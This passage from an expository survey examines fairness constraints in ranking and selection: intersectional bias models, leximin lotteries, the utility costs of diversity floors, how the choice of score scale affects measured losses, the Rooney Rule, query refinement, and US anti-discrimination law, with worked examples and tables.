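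*Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi, 2022) presents a model in which comparisons are reliable within such intersections but can be wrong across them. Each candidate's true value is drawn from the same distribution regardless of group, but the institution sees that value multiplied by a bias factor for every disadvantaged group the candidate belongs to. If the factor is 0.8 for women and 0.8 for Black candidates, a Black woman with a true value of 100 appears to have a value of 64, and a White woman with a true value of 90 appears to have a value of 72. IGF-Ratio would count choosing the Black woman over the White woman as unfair to women, although the Black woman is the better candidate. Two Black women always appear in the right order because their values are multiplied by the same factors.

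In this model, separate floors for women and for Black candidates can't recover all the true value lost to bias. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best such floors in some cases achieve only 8/9 of the value an unbiased institution would. Floors for each intersection, set close to its share of the pool, can come arbitrarily close to the full value, even if the institution doesn't know how strong the bias is. This result assumes that true values have the same distribution in every group, which a believer in formal equality of opportunity may dispute. It also requires enough places to divide among the intersections, and in the twelve-candidate example each of the six is due only two-thirds of a place.

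### Fairness to individuals and to voters

A selection can be fair within every group and still place the whole burden of a constraint on a few people. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) considers four men and four women whose scores put the men in places 1, 2, 4 and 5. Under a constraint on gender balance near the top, the highest-scoring valid ranking moves the man in fourth place down one place and the man in fifth down two, while the top two men do not drop.

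García-Soriano and Bonchi instead propose a lottery over valid rankings. They choose the probabilities by applying leximin to each person's expected gain or loss. In the example, each man loses 0.75 of a place on average under a lottery over four rankings. Higher scorers in a group keep their advantage on average, but a single draw can reverse the order. One of the four rankings puts the fourth-best person second and the second-best person fifth. The lottery therefore suits repeated searches better than a single round of admissions, where each person gets only one draw. García-Soriano and Bonchi still argue that it makes the procedure fairer even in that case.

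Citizens' assemblies use leximin in a similar way. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) tests a lottery over panels that meet quotas on seven attributes, including gender, age and ethnicity. The lottery makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. It uses no merit scores, so there is no order within a group to preserve.

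*Fairly Allocating Utility in Constrained Multiwinner Elections* (Relia, 2022) extends the idea of balancing from groups of candidates to groups of voters. In one example, ten voters in California and nine in Illinois elect a committee of four that must be diverse by race and gender and include at least two of each state's four preferred candidates. Each voter gives 7 points to their favourite of the eight candidates, 6 to the next, and so on down to 0. The highest-scoring valid committee has 286 points and includes California's favourite candidate but not Illinois's. It is worth 16 points to each California voter and 14 to each Illinois voter. Replacing one member with Illinois's favourite lowers the total to 285 but makes the committee worth 15 points to every voter.

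## The cost in utility and the alternative of changing the criteria

The admissions officer with eight applicants gave up 2 points out of 47, or about 4 per cent, for diversity. Stoyanovich and colleagues write that diversity comes "usually with modest costs in terms of quality". Only one of their experiments compares a diverse selection with the unconstrained top-k, and it uses synthetic data. The 10,000 items were split into two equal groups, and the selection took the same number from each. Scores had the same spread in both groups, but the averages were 0.1 apart in one dataset and 0.5 apart in the other. The loss was larger with the wider gap, because the items added from the lower-scoring group then replaced items that outscored them by more.

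The experiments with data on real people, such as billionaires and astronauts, measured accuracy against the best selection that met the diversity constraints, so they did not measure how much utility was lost by imposing those constraints.

Yang and colleagues measured the loss in utility on real data, using the medical survey and the computer science departments. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the unconstrained optimum. The last two columns show the further loss from balancing in-group fairness, under each of their two measures.

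| Dataset | k | Diversity constraints | Balancing, IGF-Ratio | Balancing, IGF-Aggregated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits | 20 | 28 | 5 | 3 |
| | 40 | 34 | 7 | 3 |
| | 60 | 34 | 5 | 1 |
| | 80 | 33 | 3 | 3 |
| | 100 | 28 | 4 | 5 |
| Departments | 8 | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| | 10 | 18 | 1 | 8 |
| | 12 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| | 14 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| | 16 | 11 | 3 | 1 |

The loss of 28 to 34 per cent in the medical data is large, probably because a few people have far more visits than everyone else, so replacing one of them removes a big part of the total. The floors also apply to every prefix of the ranking, which can raise the loss but not lower it compared with applying them only to the final set.

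Yang and colleagues describe the further loss from balancing as "quite small" for both datasets and every k. That is fair for the medical data, but for departments under IGF-Aggregated the loss is 8 or 9 per cent when k is 12 or less, about half the loss from the diversity constraints themselves.

The datasets in these two papers cover rich people, astronauts, subjects of Wikipedia biographies, patients and university departments, but not hiring or admissions. An employer's loss depends on the score gaps among its own applicants, which can't be predicted from these figures. Zehlike and colleagues, who include Stoyanovich, criticize unexplained choices of dataset. Their criticism also applies to Yang and Stoyanovich's 2017 paper, which used data about criminal defendants to test a method for sharing out opportunities.

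### Where the scale starts

Percentage losses also depend on where the scoring scale starts. In the example with twelve candidates, the four highest scorers total 388 and the best diverse committee totals 373, a loss of 3.9 per cent. Zehlike and colleagues reuse the example but subtract 80 from every score. The selected committees stay the same, but their totals fall to 68 and 53, so the loss becomes 22 per cent. The 2022 survey calls this drop "substantial".

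Subtracting a constant c from every score lowers the utility of every selection of k people by kc. If U is the original utility of the top-k and L is the loss in points, the percentage loss becomes

> 100 × L / (U − kc).

L stays at 15 points, but the percentage rises as c grows.

The in-group fairness measures change too. On the first committee, the IGF-Ratio for women falls from 86/96, or 0.90, to 6/16, or 0.38. (The survey prints 10/16, which uses the score of the better of the two selected women, contrary to its own definition.)

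The scale is arbitrary, yet shifting it can even change which committee the balancing method selects. With 80 subtracted, leximin still chooses A, C, E and K, whose lowest IGF-Ratio is 6/15, or 0.40. With 82 subtracted, that committee's lowest ratio is 4/13, or 0.308, while the lowest for A, C, G and I is 5/16, or 0.313. Leximin therefore switches to the second committee, which replaces the Black man and the Asian woman with the Black woman and the Asian man.

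Counts of visits and publications have a natural zero, so this problem affects losses measured from them less than it would affect losses measured from test scores. Total scores on the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, for example, ran from −86 to 424. IGF-Ratio needs positive scores, so anyone using it on this exam would first have to choose how much to add to every score.

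The problem can be avoided by comparing the loss with what the institution gains from using scores at all. The twelve candidates average 91, so a random committee of four would total 364 on average. The top four total 24 points more than that, and the best diverse committee totals 9 more. The constraints therefore remove 15 of the 24 points, or 63 per cent, wherever the scale starts. For the officer's eight applicants, they remove 2 of 11 points, or 18 per cent. The scale's starting point affects Stoyanovich and colleagues' measure of the cost of diversity, but not their accuracy measure.

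### When scores understate a group

All these figures assume accurate scores. Suppose an employer wants two finalists, and the best candidates are two men with true scores of 9 and 6 and a woman with a true score of 8. If the employer's bias halves her score to 4, it picks the two men. A rule requiring at least one woman appears to lower the total score from 15 to 13, but it raises the true total from 15 to 17.

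Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study this possibility for the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one candidate from an under-represented group and is named after a National Football League policy. Critics warn that the rule can lead to poorer selections, according to *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020).

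In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the minority group is α times the size of the majority, and the employer divides the minority's true scores by a bias factor β. True scores in both groups follow the same power law, with probability t^−(1+δ) of scoring at least t. When δ is small, a few people score far above everyone else. For a minority of any size, the rule raises the expected true utility if δ is small enough, even with only two finalists.

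A short calculation shows why. Under this power law, the second-best member of a group has on average δ/(1+δ) times the true score of the best. In a large pool, the best member of the smaller group has on average α^(1/(1+δ)) times the true score of the best member of the larger one. If the bias is so strong that both finalists would otherwise come from the larger group, the rule replaces that group's second-best member with the best of the smaller group. This raises the expected true utility if

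> α^(1/(1+δ)) > δ/(1+δ).

With δ = 1, the rule raises expected utility only if the smaller group is more than a quarter the size of the larger one. With δ = 0.1, the threshold is about 7 per cent. With δ = 3, top scores are closer together and the threshold is about 32 per cent, so the rule lowers expected utility when the smaller group is a fifth the size of the larger one.

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extends the analysis to other distributions and to several attributes. For any assumed distribution of true scores and any level of bias, suitable constraints can achieve the highest possible true utility. Zehlike and colleagues point out that the paper's experiments on the Indian exam scores used only one attribute with two values, which leaves the claim about several attributes untested.

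The argument depends on the groups having the same distribution of true scores. If the woman's score of 4 is accurate, the rule lowers the true total from 15 to 13, as it appears to. The employer sees the same scores either way, and so cannot tell from them alone whether the 4 is accurate.

Zehlike and colleagues describe two opposing assumptions, taken from work by Friedler and colleagues. One, "what you see is what you get", is that scores are close to people's real qualities. The other, "we are all equal", is that differences in scores between groups come from biased measurement. Neither can be checked directly because nobody observes the real qualities. Later job performance could provide some evidence, if the employer measures it without the same bias. Mehrotra and colleagues cite studies finding lower pay for equally qualified women and bias against women in the review of fellowship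 applications. These studies make bias plausible elsewhere but don't show how large it is in a particular employer's scores.

Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich instead correct the scores. They use a causal model of how race and gender affect scores to estimate what each person would have scored if everyone belonged to the same subgroup. The institution decides which effects to remove, so a moving company could keep gender's effect on a weight-lifting test but remove the effect of race.

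### Changing who is eligible

A floor can treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their race or sex, even if it doesn't reduce true utility. The term for this in American law is *disparate treatment*. Campbell, Silberstein, Stoyanovich and Moskovitch (2024), in *Query Refinement for Diverse Top-k Selection*, raise this objection to methods that alter a finished ranking. They propose changing the eligibility rules for everyone, but not the scores, until the top of the ranking is diverse enough.

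Their example is a foundation that awards six scholarships, with extra money for the top three. Applicants must have taken part in robotics and have a grade average of at least 3.7, and the foundation ranks them by SAT score. It wants at least three women among the six and at most one student from a high-income family among the top three. The original rule selects only two women and puts two high-income students in the top three.

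Adding Science Olympiad as an eligible activity meets both requirements. So does adding game development and lowering the minimum grade average to 3.6. The last three columns of the table show each student's place under the three rules.

| Student | Sex | Income | Activity | SAT | Original | Science Olympiad added | Game development added, grade 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | male | medium | Science Olympiad | 1590 | – | 1 | – |
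| 2 | female | low | Science Olympiad | 1580 | – | 2 | – |
| 3 | female | low | game development | 1570 | – | – | 1 |
| 4 | male | high | robotics | 1560 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | female | low | Science Olympiad | 1550 | – | 4 | – |
| 7 | male | low | robotics | 1540 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | female | high | robotics | 1530 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | male | high | robotics | 1520 | 4 | – | 5 |
| 11 | female | low | robotics | 1490 | 5 | – | 6 |
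| 12 | male | medium | robotics | 1480 | 6 | – | – |

Both changes raise the total SAT score from 9,120, the first to 9,350 and the second to 9,210. Widening eligibility can never lower the utility of the top-k, because everyone who qualified before still qualifies. But the foundation gives up part of its original criterion. No eligible student loses a place to someone with a lower score, so the selection is also fair within every group of eligible applicants. Some students still lose out. For example, student 11, a low-income woman, loses her scholarship when Science Olympiad is added.

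The method looks for the smallest change that works, and which change is smallest depends on how the institution measures it. One measure compares the old and new rules by adding the relative change in each numerical threshold to the *Jaccard distance* between the two lists of activities. That distance is 1 minus the share of activities on either list that appear on both. By this measure, adding Science Olympiad is the smaller change, at 0.5 compared with 0.53 for the other change. Another measure is the Jaccard distance between the old and new top three students, which is 0.8 for adding Science Olympiad and 0.5 for the other change. The other change also displaces only one of the original six students, while adding Science Olympiad displaces three.

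A refinement can tighten a rule as well as relax it. In a test on 21,790 law students, the original rule admitted students from one region with a grade average of at least 3.0. The target was 50 women among the 100 with the highest law school admission test scores. The closest rule that met the target added a second region but raised the minimum average to 4.0. The new rule applies to everyone, but it excludes many students who qualified under the original one.

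Sometimes no choice of which qualifications to accept achieves the desired diversity. In one of Campbell and colleagues' examples, six candidates have scores of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only those with 3 and 1 belong to group B. The candidates scoring 6, 3 and 2 have one qualification, and the others have a second. The institution wants two members of B in the top three. If it accepts both qualifications, the top three includes nobody from B, and if it accepts only one, whichever it is, the top three includes one member of B. With a floor of two, the institution would select both members of B.

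In such cases, the method accepts a rule that comes close enough to the targets. Campbell and colleagues failed to find a solution in only 2 of 132 experiments, but they chose targets that were achievable in most cases. Their default tolerance was also generous, allowing an average shortfall of 50 per cent, so three women in the top ten were enough when the target was five.

### Changing how candidates are scored

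An institution can also keep the same applicants and change the scoring formula. Zehlike and colleagues describe a method that Asudeh, Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Das published in 2019. In their illustration, an admissions officer gives equal weight to school grades and verbal SAT scores and wants at least 200 women among the 500 people admitted, but the formula selects only 150. The method searches for the weights closest to the original ones that meet the target, for example 0.45 for grades and 0.55 for the SAT.

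There are infinitely many possible weights, but the ranking changes only at weights where two candidates tie. In the table of eight applicants, b has 4 for grades and 5 for verbal SAT, while d has 5 and 4. If w is the weight on grades and 1 − w is the weight on verbal SAT, b scores 5 − w and d scores 4 + w. They tie at w = 0.5, and d ranks higher for any larger w. With two criteria, each pair of candidates has at most one such crossing point, unless they tie at every weight. Eight applicants therefore have at most 28 crossing points, and the method needs to check only the ranges of weights between these points.

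### Whether the law accepts a neutral rule

Campbell and colleagues say that changing the rule is usually legal because everyone goes through the same evaluation, but they cite no legal authority. American law only partly supports the claim.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A 1991 amendment also forbids them to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on those grounds. This casts doubt on the legality of giving each group its own cut-off, as the 2018 algorithm does, at least when the score comes from a test. Yang and colleagues give compliance with Title VII as a possible reason for diversity constraints, but the Act does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance in the workforce. In 1979 and 1987, however, the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary plans favouring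 under-represented groups.

The US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. A college would now find it very hard to defend requiring a minimum number of students from a racial group.

A neutral rule is legally safer, but it can still be discriminatory even when it applies to everyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded everyone's results on a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing how they differed by race. The Court still found disparate treatment, because the city had acted on account of race without strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for discrimination. Refinement likewise involves changing a rule after examining the make-up of its result.

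The Court distinguished this from designing a test in advance to give everyone a fair opportunity. An institution could come closer to designing its test in advance by using last year's applicants to refine its rules, then publishing the rules before the next round. But it could then no longer be sure that the new selection would meet its targets.

Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia made a change of this kind when it dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top students from each middle school, partly to increase diversity. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2024. In July 2025, however, the Justice Department issued guidance, which does not bind the courts, telling recipients of federal money that neutral criteria are unlawful if they are intended to favour people by race or sex.
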